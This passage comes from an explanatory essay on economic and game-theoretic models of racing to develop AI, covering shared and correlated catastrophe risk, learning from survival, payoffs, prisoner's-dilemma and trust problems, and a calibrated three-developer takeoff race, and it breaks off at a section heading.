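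Suppose a developer in a technology race can eliminate its own 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its two rivals are perfectly safe, this raises the probability of survival by 10 percentage points. If each rival also carries a 10% risk, the gain is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 points. If each carries a 50% risk, the gain is only 2.5 points, because the developer's care makes a difference only when neither rival causes a catastrophe. Carelessness by some developers can therefore lead others to take less care, even if there is no prize for winning the race. Kunreuther and Heal also show the reverse, that persuading a few firms to invest in security may make it worthwhile for all the others.

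The airline-security model fits technology races poorly in two respects. Airlines decide once whether to pay for security, and investing loses them money but doesn't put them behind in a race. A careless airline also endangers itself more than it endangers others, whereas a catastrophe in the technology-race models ends the race for every developer, whoever causes it.

### A danger that all developers share

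The sum rule assumes that developers' accidents are independent, which is false if developers use the same methods or face the same unknown fact about the technology. If three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1%. If a single hidden flaw decides all three outcomes, either all three developers cause a catastrophe or none does, so the chance is 10%.

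The technology is no safer for any single developer in the second case, since each still has a 10% probability of failing. The expected number of failures, including any that would follow the first, is also 0.3 in both cases. Correlation makes failures more likely to occur together, and the second and third add no harm beyond that done by the first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that, during the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and some of his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. If the fear had been correct, it would have applied to every country's bomb, because all countries share the same atmosphere. One successful test was therefore evidence that bombs from later programmes would not ignite the atmosphere either.

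A shared danger can also create risk over time. Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability 0.1 and otherwise harmless. If it is dangerous, each developer creates a hazard of 10% a year, so the average hazard is again 1% a year per developer. The table compares the risk over ten years in this case with the risk from a known hazard of 1% a year.

| Number of developers | Known hazard of 1% a year | One chance in ten that all face 10% a year |
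|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 9.5% |

If the technology is dangerous, three developers accumulate a hazard of 3 over ten years, and a catastrophe is 95% likely. The chance that it is dangerous is one in ten, so the total risk is 9.5%. The third developer adds 0.9 percentage points to that total, compared with 7.8 points when the hazard is known, because if the technology is dangerous, the first two would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway.

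A single developer's risk over ten years is also lower, at 6.3% instead of 9.5%, even though its hazard starts at 1% a year in both cases. This is because its risk in every year depends on whether the technology is dangerous, just as the three developers' risks do. A dangerous technology would probably cause a catastrophe early, and a harmless one never would.

The maximum rule also gave 9.5% for three developers, but this was a coincidence. In this example, the risk from a shared unknown danger can never exceed 10%, no matter how long the race lasts or how many developers join, whereas under the maximum rule it would keep rising towards 100%.

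The effect of correlation depends on how much the developers' common hazard might vary. If the technology had an even chance of being harmless or of carrying a hazard of 2% a year, the average would still be 1%, but three developers would face a 22.6% risk over ten years, slightly less than the 25.9% if the hazard were known to be 1%. Correlation makes a large difference only when most of the expected danger comes from a small chance that the technology is very dangerous. In that case, finding out in advance whether the technology is dangerous helps much more than limiting the number of developers, which achieves little.

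### Learning from survival

If the hazard is uncertain, every year without a catastrophe is evidence that the technology is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is dangerous after t safe years with three developers is

0.1·e^(−0.3t) / (0.1·e^(−0.3t) + 0.9).

The first term in the denominator is the probability that the technology is dangerous but has not yet caused a catastrophe. The second is the probability that it is harmless.

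| Safe years so far | Probability that the technology is dangerous | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With a known hazard of 1% a year for each developer, the risk in the next year would be 3.0% throughout.

More developers learn faster whether the technology is dangerous, as long as they all face the same danger. After ten safe years with only one developer, the probability that the technology is dangerous would still be 3.9%. But in the example with three developers, lowering that probability from 10% to 0.6% carries a 9.5% risk of catastrophe.

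A safe record is also evidence only about what developers have already done. The calculation assumes that the technology stays the same for ten years. If its capabilities rise every year, ten safe years with weaker systems may be weak evidence about the next year, and they provide no evidence about a hazard that begins only above a capability level developers have not yet reached.

A further objection concerns catastrophes that would leave no observers. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors will never find such an event in their past, however likely it was, and may therefore underestimate the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether this should stop survivors from treating their own survival as evidence about the risk. The objection matters less for accidents that ruin an industry but leave observers alive.

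### Combining shared and separate hazards

Real developers presumably share some dangers and not others. Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin (1967), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, provide a simple way to combine them. They consider machines with two components that may fail through three kinds of shock. One kind destroys only the first component, another only the second, and a common shock destroys both at once. If these arrive independently at rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂, the probability that the first component survives beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

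exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂·max(s, t)).

This formula contains both the sum rule and the maximum rule. If s and t are capability levels instead of dates, the first two terms describe a separate threshold for each developer, and their hazards add up. The last term describes a common threshold like the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where only the more advanced developer's level matters.

Suppose each of three developers faces a hazard of 1% a year, of which a fraction c comes from a common shock. The separate parts add up to 3(1 − c)% a year and the common part adds c% only once, so the total hazard is (3 − 2c)% a year. Over ten years, the probability of catastrophe is 25.9% if none of the hazard is shared, 18.1% if half is shared and 9.5% if all of it is. The ten-year probability for any single developer, considered alone, is 9.5% in all three cases.

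The common-shock model is useful because it changes the correlation between developers without changing the risk that each of them faces. It fits a cause that affects all developers at once, such as a fault in software that they all run. It fits less well when developers have copied the same flawed method, since each may then fail at a different time. Marshall and Olkin also take all the rates as known, so survival in their model provides no information about them. A model in which developers gradually learn about a danger must treat the rates as uncertain, as in the example of the possibly harmless technology.

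## How survival enters each developer's payoff

Total risk affects a developer's choices only through what the developer stands to lose, so the models weight each future gain by the probability that no catastrophe occurs before the developer receives it.

### A hazard works like a discount rate

Discounting at rate r multiplies the value of income at time t by e^(−rt), and a constant hazard h multiplies it by e^(−ht), the chance of surviving until then. Together they multiply it by e^(−(r+h)t), so the hazard has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. A permanent income of y a year is therefore worth y/(r + h) instead of y/r. If y = 2 and the discount rate is 4% a year, the income is worth 50 with no hazard, 40 with a hazard of 1% a year, and 25 with a hazard of 4% a year.

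Fudenberg and Koh weight profits by the survival probability in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a hazard rate that changes as the race goes on. Gan multiplies both the expected prize and the value of the rest of the firm by the survival probability.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) infer from the same arithmetic that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction have less incentive to invest in preventing it. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly the sum of two rates, the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else. A family of constant size discounts only for the risk of extinction, because births replace members who die individually. A higher extinction risk raises both discount rates, so people who recognise it become more impatient.

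Whether this follows depends on what the investment achieves. The table shows how much three kinds of safety measure add to the value of the permanent income of 2 a year.

| Hazard per year | Value of the income | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from eliminating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.0 | 0.82 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4% | 25.0 | 0.32 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 14.3 | 0.10 | 7.9 | 35.7 |
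| 20% | 8.3 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 41.7 |

The paradox holds for a measure that removes a small, fixed amount of hazard, but not for one that removes all of it, because removing all the hazard is worth more when the hazard is higher. Halving the hazard is worth most when the initial hazard is at an intermediate level, about 5.7% a year in this example.

Growiec and Prettner also take the hazard as given, whereas a developer creates part of the hazard it faces. Economists who study fisheries and lakes have long worked on this problem. In *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) report that earlier work on resources that might collapse was ambiguous about whether the threat leads a manager to use more or less of them. A possible collapse makes the future worth less, which favours using the resource now, but using less of it can make the collapse less likely.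 They find that if the event changes how the system behaves instead of destroying the stock, a risk that depends on the manager's actions always favours caution. Technology races resemble the ambiguous case, because a catastrophe ends the game.

### The payoff in the two-rate race

To turn the two-rate race, with its success rate a and catastrophe rate m per unit of effort, into a payoff, we need to put a value on each thing that can happen to developer i:

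- It earns an income of y a year for as long as nobody has succeeded or caused a catastrophe.
- It receives W if it wins.
- It receives L if another developer wins.
- It receives −D if anyone causes a catastrophe, so D = 0 means that it has nothing left.

W and L include all profits after the race, and effort itself costs nothing. Let V_i be the expected value of the developer's position while the race continues, and X_other the total effort of its rivals. With constant rates, V_i stays the same until the race ends, so the developer's expected return per year must equal r·V_i:

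r·V_i = y + a·x_i·(W − V_i) + a·X_other·(L − V_i) − m·X·(D + V_i).

Each term after y is the rate of an event multiplied by the change in value it would bring. The stake, which is what the developer loses in a catastrophe, is D + V_i, because its prospects in the race disappear along with D. Solving for V_i gives

V_i = (a·x_i·W + a·X_other·L + y − m·X·D)/(r + (a+m)·X).

The total hazard m·X adds to the discount rate in the denominator and multiplies the loss D in the numerator. If D is zero, the hazard affects the payoff only through the discount rate.

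### When more effort pays

A little more effort makes it slightly more likely that the developer's own research ends the race. If it does, the result is a success with probability q = a/(a+m) and a catastrophe with probability 1 − q, so it is worth q·W − (1−q)·D on average. The developer gives up V_i in exchange, since the race is then over. More effort pays if the exchange is favourable, that is, if q·W − (1−q)·D exceeds V_i. When we substitute the formula for V_i, the developer's own effort cancels out and the condition becomes

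q·W − (1−q)·D + a·X_other·(W−L)/r > y/r.

The expression q·W − (1−q)·D is the average value of the developer's own research if it ends the race today. On the right, y/r is the value of keeping the present income forever, as the developer would if everyone stopped.

The remaining term, a·X_other·(W−L)/r, measures the pressure from rivals. Rivals succeed at rate a·X_other, and W − L is what the developer loses by coming second. Dividing by r converts this yearly rate of loss into a lump sum. The term is zero if no rival is working or if losing is as good as winning.

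Because the condition doesn't depend on the developer's own effort, the developer should work either as hard as it can or not at all. This result assumes that effort is free. If each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, many developers would choose something in between.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a problem of trust

Suppose two developers each choose, once and permanently, whether to race with one unit of effort or stop. Let W = 100, L = 20, y = 2 a year, r = 0.04, a = 0.1 and D = 0. If both stop, each keeps an income worth 2/0.04 = 50.

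At q = 0.6, the catastrophe rate m is about 0.067 a year for each developer that races. A lone racer receives (10 + 2)/(0.04 + 0.167), or 58.1. The developer that stopped receives (2 + 2)/(0.04 + 0.167), or 19.4, because it keeps its income only until the race ends and then has a chance of the loser's payoff. If both race, each receives (10 + 2 + 2)/(0.04 + 0.333), or 37.5. The table compares these results with those for a more dangerous technology, where q is 0.4 and m is 0.15.

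| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 58.1 for the racer, 19.4 for the other | 41.4 for the racer, 13.8 for the other |
| Both race | 37.5 each | 25.9 each |

The game at q = 0.6 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that both stop. A developer that expects its rival to stop gains 8.1 by racing, and one that expects its rival to race gains 18.1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium. A mutual promise to stop would fail even if both sides believed it, because each would then gain by breaking it.

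At q = 0.4, racing against a developer that has stopped yields 41.4, less than the 50 from stopping too, but racing is still the better reply to a racer. This makes the game a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both stop and another in which both race. Both developers prefer the first, so each has reason to race only if it doubts that the other will stop. In this example, a developer should stop only if it is at least 58% confident that its rival will.

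Under the decision rule, one game turns into the other at q = 0.5. If the rival has stopped, racing is the better choice when 100q exceeds 50. If the rival races, the pressure term adds 200 to the left side, so racing is better at any q. The dilemma ends above q = 0.83, where the technology is safe enough that both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual stopping.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) takes a similar approach in modeling the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse, but adding an existential risk that accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

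### How a rival's hazard encourages recklessness

A hazard that a developer can't control reduces the value of the future that its restraint would protect, so a more dangerous race won't necessarily make everyone more careful.

Suppose a developer has q = 0.4 and its only rival has stopped. The developer's research is worth 40 on average if it ends the race, so the developer prefers to keep its income, which is worth 50. Now suppose there is a second rival, so careless that it could cause a catastrophe but will never succeed. This rival creates a hazard of b a year until somebody wins, which reduces the value of the income to 2/(0.04 + b). At b = 1% the income is worth 40, and at any higher hazard the developer does better by racing, even though its own research is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to succeed.

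When D is zero, mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium even when the danger is extreme. If q falls to 0.01, a race ends in catastrophe 99% of the time. Each developer then has a payoff of 0.70 if both race, compared with 50 if both stop. But a developer that stops while its rival races has a payoff of only 0.40. The rival's racing alone eliminates nearly all of the future's expected value, and a developer that also races at least has a small chance of winning before the catastrophe.

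### What a large loss changes

A positive D makes catastrophe worse than having nothing left. The table shows one developer's payoffs as D rises, with q again set to 0.6, the value that earlier made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows how confident the developer must be that its rival will stop in order for stopping to be the better choice for it too.

| D | Both stop | Only this developer races | Only the rival races | Both race | Confidence needed to stop |
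|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58.1 | 19.4 | 37.5 | Racing is always better |
| 100 | 50 | 25.8 | −12.9 | 1.8 | 38% |
| 300 | 50 | −38.7 | −77.4 | −69.6 | 8% |
| 600 | 50 | −135.5 | −174.2 | −176.8 | Stopping is always better |

If its rival has stopped, a developer gains by racing only until D exceeds 25, a quarter of the prize. If its rival is racing, it gains by racing until D exceeds 525, more than five times the prize. Between these values, both stopping and both racing are equilibria, so the dilemma becomes a problem of trust, in which a developer should stop only if it is confident enough that its rival will stop too. The confidence needed falls quickly as D rises. At D = 300, a developer should stop even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

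### The suicide region

Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) asks why the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Standard theories of investment predict that investors will delay when a project is irreversible and its outcome is very uncertain. The May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter any player if all players share it.

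Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost of I. Let G be the value of the technology and p the probability that it is safe. If it is safe, the player who deploys it (the leader) receives a share 1 − S of its value and the follower receives S. If it isn't, each of them loses D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)·p·G − (1 − p)·D − I

follower: S·p·G − (1 − p)·D.

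The expected loss (1 − p)·D is the same in both lines. When a player compares going first with going second, it therefore cancels, and going first is better whenever

G > I/((1 − 2S)·p).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. However large D becomes, this threshold for deployment stays where it is. But D does affect whether the leader can expect to gain anything from deploying, which requires

G > (I + (1 − p)·D)/((1 − S)·p).

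The suicide region lies between the two thresholds. There, a player would rather lead than follow although it expects to lose by leading. Suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), p is 0.6, I is 12 and D is 100. The region then runs from G = 20 to G = 86.7. At G = 50, the leader's expected payoff is 30 − 40 − 12 = −22, and the follower's is −40. If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold remains at 20 while the upper one moves to 686.7. A more terrible catastrophe widens the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. (Tan's proof of this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.)

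Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The cancellation depends on comparing leading with following, as Tan does. Somebody deploys in either case, so waiting offers no protection. If neither player deploys, neither pays I or risks D, and each has a payoff of zero. In the example with G = 50 and D = 100, this is better than the leader's −22, so a player who expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Within the suicide region, it is therefore an equilibrium for both players to race and also for both to hold back, which makes the one-time choice a problem of trust, like the two-rate race at q = 0.4.

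Tan makes the same point with a comparison to nuclear war. If a country survives by not striking first, the threshold for a first strike becomes (I + (1 − p)·D)/p, where p is now the chance that the strike succeeds. This threshold rises with D and equals the upper threshold of the suicide region when the winner takes everything. The two situations differ only in whether waiting prevents the catastrophe.

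Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a model for the research organisation RAND, find that cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Players in the RAND model choose whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one and assume their rival will accelerate. Governments may think this way, but a treaty or other agreement would be meant to change that belief, and Tan's model takes it as given.

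Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals how bad a full one would be, would not slow the race, because it raises only D. But even in Tan's model, the effect depends on what people learn from the accident. If it also persuaded both players that the technology is less likely to be safe than they had thought, and p fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold for going first would rise from 20 to 60, and at G = 50 neither player would want to lead.

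### When a developer's own effort adds hazard

Tan's model has one deployment and one chance of catastrophe, which is the same whichever developer deploys. A developer that joins a two-rate race adds its own hazard, so the loss from catastrophe should no longer cancel completely.

In the decision rule, the danger from rivals, m·X_other·D, drops out because it is the same whether or not the developer works harder. The developer's own contribution remains as −(1−q)·D. If D is large enough, this term outweighs the pressure from rivals, which is why mutual racing disappeared above D = 525 in the earlier example.

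That value is so high because joining a race already under way adds little to the expected loss. At q = 0.6, the chance of catastrophe is 40% with one racer or two, but a second racer shortens the average race from six years to three. Any catastrophe then comes sooner and is discounted less, so the expected discounted loss rises from 0.323·D to 0.357·D. Joining therefore adds about 0.035·D to the developer's expected loss and 18.1 to the rest of its payoff, which makes it worthwhile until D reaches 525. Starting a race when the rival has stopped adds the full 0.323·D to the expected loss and only 8.1 to the rest of the payoff, so it is worthwhile only until D reaches 25.

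The model approaches Tan's complete cancellation as the developer becomes more patient. If the discount rate is 1% instead of 4%, racing against a rival that races remains worthwhile until D reaches 1,650. With almost no discounting, the timing of an equally likely catastrophe hardly matters. These results assume that the rival continues whatever the developer does. A developer whose restraint would persuade its rival to stop could avoid the whole expected loss.

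It also assumes the two developers are equally dangerous. Suppose one creates twice as much hazard per unit of effort as the other, with m = 0.133 against 0.067. The more dangerous developer's participation now makes a catastrophe more likely as well as earlier, and racing against its safer rival stops being worthwhile at D = 94 instead of 525.

In the opposite case, a large D can encourage racing. A relatively safe developer that races against a dangerous rival might win before the rival causes a catastrophe. If the rival is twice as dangerous, joining the race lowers the eventual chance of catastrophe from 57% to 50%. If the developer joins, any catastrophe would also tend to come sooner, but with the numbers used here, the lower chance of catastrophe outweighs this once the rival's hazard per unit of effort is more than 40% higher than the developer's own. Above that threshold, a larger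 D increases the developer's gain from racing.

Tan calls the corresponding term the saviour premium. If a player believes that its own system is safe with probability p_self and its rival's with probability p_rival, leading instead of following is worth an extra D·(p_self − p_rival). With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and D = 100, the premium lowers the minimum value at which the player would deploy its system from 20 to 3.3. Once D exceeds 120, the player would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. The premium depends on beliefs, so two equally dangerous players may both rush to deploy because each believes its own system is safer.

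### Zero, as bad as losing, or worse

Only the differences between W, L, D and y/r affect the developer's decision. Adding 1,000 to all four would not change it. A catastrophe valued at zero can therefore still be worse than the other outcomes. In the numerical example, where D = 0, it is 20 worse than losing the race and 50 worse than a lasting stop.

Zero is a reasonable payoff after a catastrophe for a company that cares only about its profits, since its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Fudenberg and Koh make this assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Gan also assumes that a catastrophe eliminates what each firm has at stake and adds no further loss.

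A state that expects its rival to use the technology to conquer it may regard defeat as no better than catastrophe. This is the case of maximum enmity, e = 1, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the two-rate race it means L = −D, so the advantage of winning over losing is W + D and the pressure from rivals increases with D. In the example at q = 0.6, each additional unit of D then subtracts 0.4 from the left side of the decision rule through the developer's own hazard but adds 2.5 by making defeat worse. At D = 600, a developer with L = 20 should stop even if its rival races, but a developer with L = −600 should race if its rival does. As long as L = −D, the same is true at any larger D.

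The same cost of catastrophe can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how the modeller values defeat. Tan describes the loser of the AGI race as losing its sovereignty, but with S = 0 and a safe technology, the formula gives the follower zero, which is better than the −D of a catastrophe. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the follower would lose D whether or not the technology was safe, while the leader would lose D only if it was unsafe. The loss would no longer cancel, and a larger D would give each player a stronger reason to go first.

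D measures how much of a catastrophe's harm the developer takes into account when deciding whether to race. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm but the developer counts only 100 of them, D is 100. For the selfish person in Growiec and Prettner's model, extinction is no worse than dying alone, so a leader with such preferences would count at most the rest of their own life. Someone who cares about descendants would also count the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

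## Why separate developers go faster than they would jointly

A developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and may take market leadership from its rivals, but they share the added danger. Gan calculates how much each of these two incentives speeds up a race, using the takeoff model in which safety knowledge gradually reduces the hazard. In the main scenario, three racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule gave all three the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

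### What each developer maximises

Each of N developers chooses x, the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, and keeps it constant throughout the takeoff. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The choice of x determines T, the month in which the developer finishes, and H, the cumulative hazard along its path. Developer n's payoff is

e^(−(H₁ + … + H_N)/N) · e^(−r·T_n) · (Π·p_n + B).

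The first factor is the probability, under the average rule, that no developer causes a catastrophe. It covers every developer's whole path, so a developer that finishes first can still lose everything to an accident at a slower rival. The second factor discounts the payoff according to when the developer itself finishes, at a rate r of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

The last factor is what the developer has if all goes well. B is the value of its business without the prize, Π is the value of commercial leadership, and p_n is its chance of winning that leadership. Gan sets Π at three times B. If B is 100, the prize is 300, and each of three equal developers expects 100 from the prize on top of its secure 100. The prize then makes up half of the industry's total value, a fraction that Gan calls π:

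π = Π/(Π + N·B).

### A contest over finishing dates

To determine who wins the prize, Gan uses a contest function, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. Economists apply such formulas to a wide range of rivalries, from tournaments to wars and sports, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, point out. The two-rate race already contains one, because each developer's chance of being the winner, if there is one, equals its share of total effort. This is the ratio form. Gan uses the logit form, with finishing dates in place of efforts:

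p_n = e^(−κ·T_n) / (e^(−κ·T₁) + … + e^(−κ·T_N)).

The constant κ measures how much finishing early matters. Each month by which a developer finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is random, and if κ is very large, the first to finish almost certainly wins. In Gan's scenario κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that finishes a year before both of its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together.

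The ratio and logit forms can each be derived either from random shocks to the contestants' performance or from general axioms, as Jia and Skaperdas (2011) note in *Technologies of Conflict*. The odds stay the same in the ratio form if every contestant doubles their effort, and in the logit form if every contestant finishes a month earlier.

A one-month lead is therefore worth the same in an 18-month race as in a 69-month one. This is debatable for a technology that accelerates. At racing speed, developers cover the second half of Gan's capability index in only about three months, so a one-month lead means a much larger capability gap near the end than near the start. Gan treats the formula as a simplified description of the market, in which p_n is the chance of winning the commercial prize, not of finishing first. Customers may, for example, switch to a better model that arrives later.

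### What a month of delay must achieve

The developer must decide whether waiting one more month is worthwhile. The benefit of waiting is the value of a month, V, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from an extra month of delay. Because the payoff is a product, small percentage changes in its factors add up, which makes it easy to compare waiting with not waiting.

Suppose all developers are level and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month earlier.

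- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r, or 0.25%.
- Its chance of winning rises by κ·(1/N)·(1 − 1/N). With three developers, this is about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 300 that is worth 5, or 2.5% of the 200 that the developer expects in total. The general formula for this gain is κ(N−1)π/N.
- Its own cumulative hazard rises by V. Under the average rule, the total rises by V/N, which lowers the developer's payoff by the same percentage.

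The developer stops adjusting its speed when the loss equals the gains, that is, when V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition for a race:

V = N·r + κ(N−1)π.

If the prize is a lottery, finishing earlier doesn't improve anyone's chances. The term with κ disappears and leaves

V = N·r.

Under a common rule, all developers finish a month earlier together. The total hazard then rises by the full V, while the gain from discounting is still r. The prize goes to one of them whatever they do, so it gives the group no reason to hurry. The best common pace satisfies

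V = r.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. Developers delay another month if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard by more than the hurdle. With three developers, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under the common rule, 0.75% without a contest, and 8.25% in the race.

A higher hurdle leads to faster development only if V rises with research speed, as it does in Gan's baseline. Developers who move fast have little safety knowledge and still face much hazard, so an extra month helps them a lot. After several years of slow development, safety knowledge has already removed most of the danger, so another month helps little.

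### Whose losses a developer counts

Gan describes each racing developer as counting only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. The developer knows the hazard exactly and counts the full loss of its own business, but it leaves out the losses that the same catastrophe would cause its rivals.

At the racing pace, with B again at 100, each developer has 200 at stake. One developer that finishes a month earlier adds 2.75% to the total cumulative hazard, so each of the three loses about 5.5 in expected value. (Strictly, all these amounts should be multiplied by the chance of survival and the discount factor, but these are the same for everyone and cancel out.)

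| Effect of one developer finishing a month earlier | On that developer | On its two rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| Higher hazard | −5.5 | −11 |
| Earlier payoff | +0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of winning the prize | +5 | −5 |
| Total | 0 | −16 |

The developer's last month of haste costs its rivals 16, but the developer itself breaks even, so it has no reason to change its speed. The rivals lose 11 through the added danger, which is the hazard externality. They lose the other 5 through worse odds, which economists call business stealing. Business stealing only transfers money within the industry, but it gives the developer most of its reason to hurry. The three developers together lose 16.5 through the added danger and gain 0.5 because one payoff arrives sooner. The loss is 33 times the gain, which is also the ratio between the hurdles of 8.25% and 0.25%.

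Each developer counts one Nth of the loss because it owns one of the N equal businesses that the catastrophe destroys. This fraction doesn't depend on Gan's average rule. If the hazards of three developers were added instead, a month of haste by one of them would create three times as much hazard for everyone, but that developer would still count only one of the three businesses it endangers. A developer that owned half of the industry's total value would count half of the loss.

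The two-player game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the same externality. Each player loses D in a catastrophe, so a planner acting for both counts 2D. In the earlier example, deployment costs 12, the technology is safe with probability 0.6, and D is 100. A player that counts only its own loss would deploy once the technology is worth more than 86.7, while the planner would wait until it is worth 153.3. At a value of 120, the player that deploys expects to gain 20 and the other expects to lose 40.

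Because of the cancellation effect, however, Tan's racing players ignore even their own D when they choose between leading and following. Gan's developers do consider their own D, because their own speed raises the total hazard, so they hold back a little, but far less than a common rule would require.

Both the race and Gan's common rule leave out effects on people outside the industry. The common rule therefore shows what would be best for the developers, which may not be best for society. Suppose that the public's loss from a catastrophe would be nine times the developers' combined loss, and that the public gained nothing from an earlier finish. A planner who included the public's loss would accept another month of delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.025%, a tenth of what the common rule requires. If the public benefited from earlier AI, the planner would require a larger reduction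 for the same delay.

### The calibrated race

The three conditions lead to very different outcomes.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate developers, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Developers can finish in less than six years with a research share of 0.06% because their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times the computing power a racing developer uses for research at the start. If growth in computing power slowed, developers following the common rule would need either a larger share or much more time.

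All three developers would be better off under the common rule. With B at 100, Gan's payoff formula gives each about 48 in the race and 159 under the rule. But if one developer returned to a research share of 50% while the other two kept to the rule, its payoff would rise to about 224, and the others' would fall to 54. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the two-rate race at q = 0.6. Unlike the firms modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan's developers never race at an expected loss, because their worst payoff is zero.

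Gan imposes both the 75% risk in the last row of the table and the 50% research share, so the row is not a prediction that competition produces a 75% risk. The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its worked example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. The group estimates that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce this to about 40%. It says that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and that it gives the numbers "for the sake of example".

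Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same 40% reduction, and uses this to work out how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes a discount rate, a value for the prize and a division between state and step hazard. With these assumptions and the 50% research share, the hazard model gives a value of a month of 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so Gan chooses κ to account for the remaining 7.5%.

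The calibration predicts how the developers would behave if their incentives changed. The outcomes in the first two rows of the table follow from the model once Gan fixes its inputs.

### The contest as a remainder

κ is set to make the race as fast as Gan assumes, so the contest's estimated effect includes every reason for haste that the model leaves out. A higher discount rate would reduce that effect. If developers discounted at 12% a year, the hurdle without a contest would be 3% a month, and the contest would have to account for 5.25% instead of 7.5%.

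Developers' beliefs about the danger could matter even more. Gan assumes they know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose they thought the cumulative hazard was a tenth of its true size, so that a full-speed takeoff seemed to carry a 13% risk. A month of delay would then seem worth about 0.83%. Discounting and the externality supply 0.75%, so developers would race at 50% with almost no contest. An observer who saw only their speed couldn't tell whether they cared intensely about winning or didn't believe the risk was 75%. The difference matters for policy because evidence about the danger would slow the second group but not the first.

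The racing speed also determines only the product of κ and π, not their separate values. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15 to produce the same speed, and a one-year lead would multiply a developer's odds by six instead of 2.5.

Small differences in κ have large effects on the outcome:

| Effect of a one-year lead on a developer's odds | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
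|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.6 | 8% | 49% |
| Multiplied by 2.1 | 25% | 66% |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Multiplied by 2.7 | 75% | 79% |

The research share is so sensitive because the value of a month changes slowly at these speeds. That value rises only from about 4.5% to 8.3% as the share goes from 8% to 50%, so a modest increase in the hurdle requires a much larger share. The probability of catastrophe changes less than the share does, partly because doubling the share from 25% to 50% shortens the takeoff only from 22.1 months to 18.

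### How much of the risk comes from the prize

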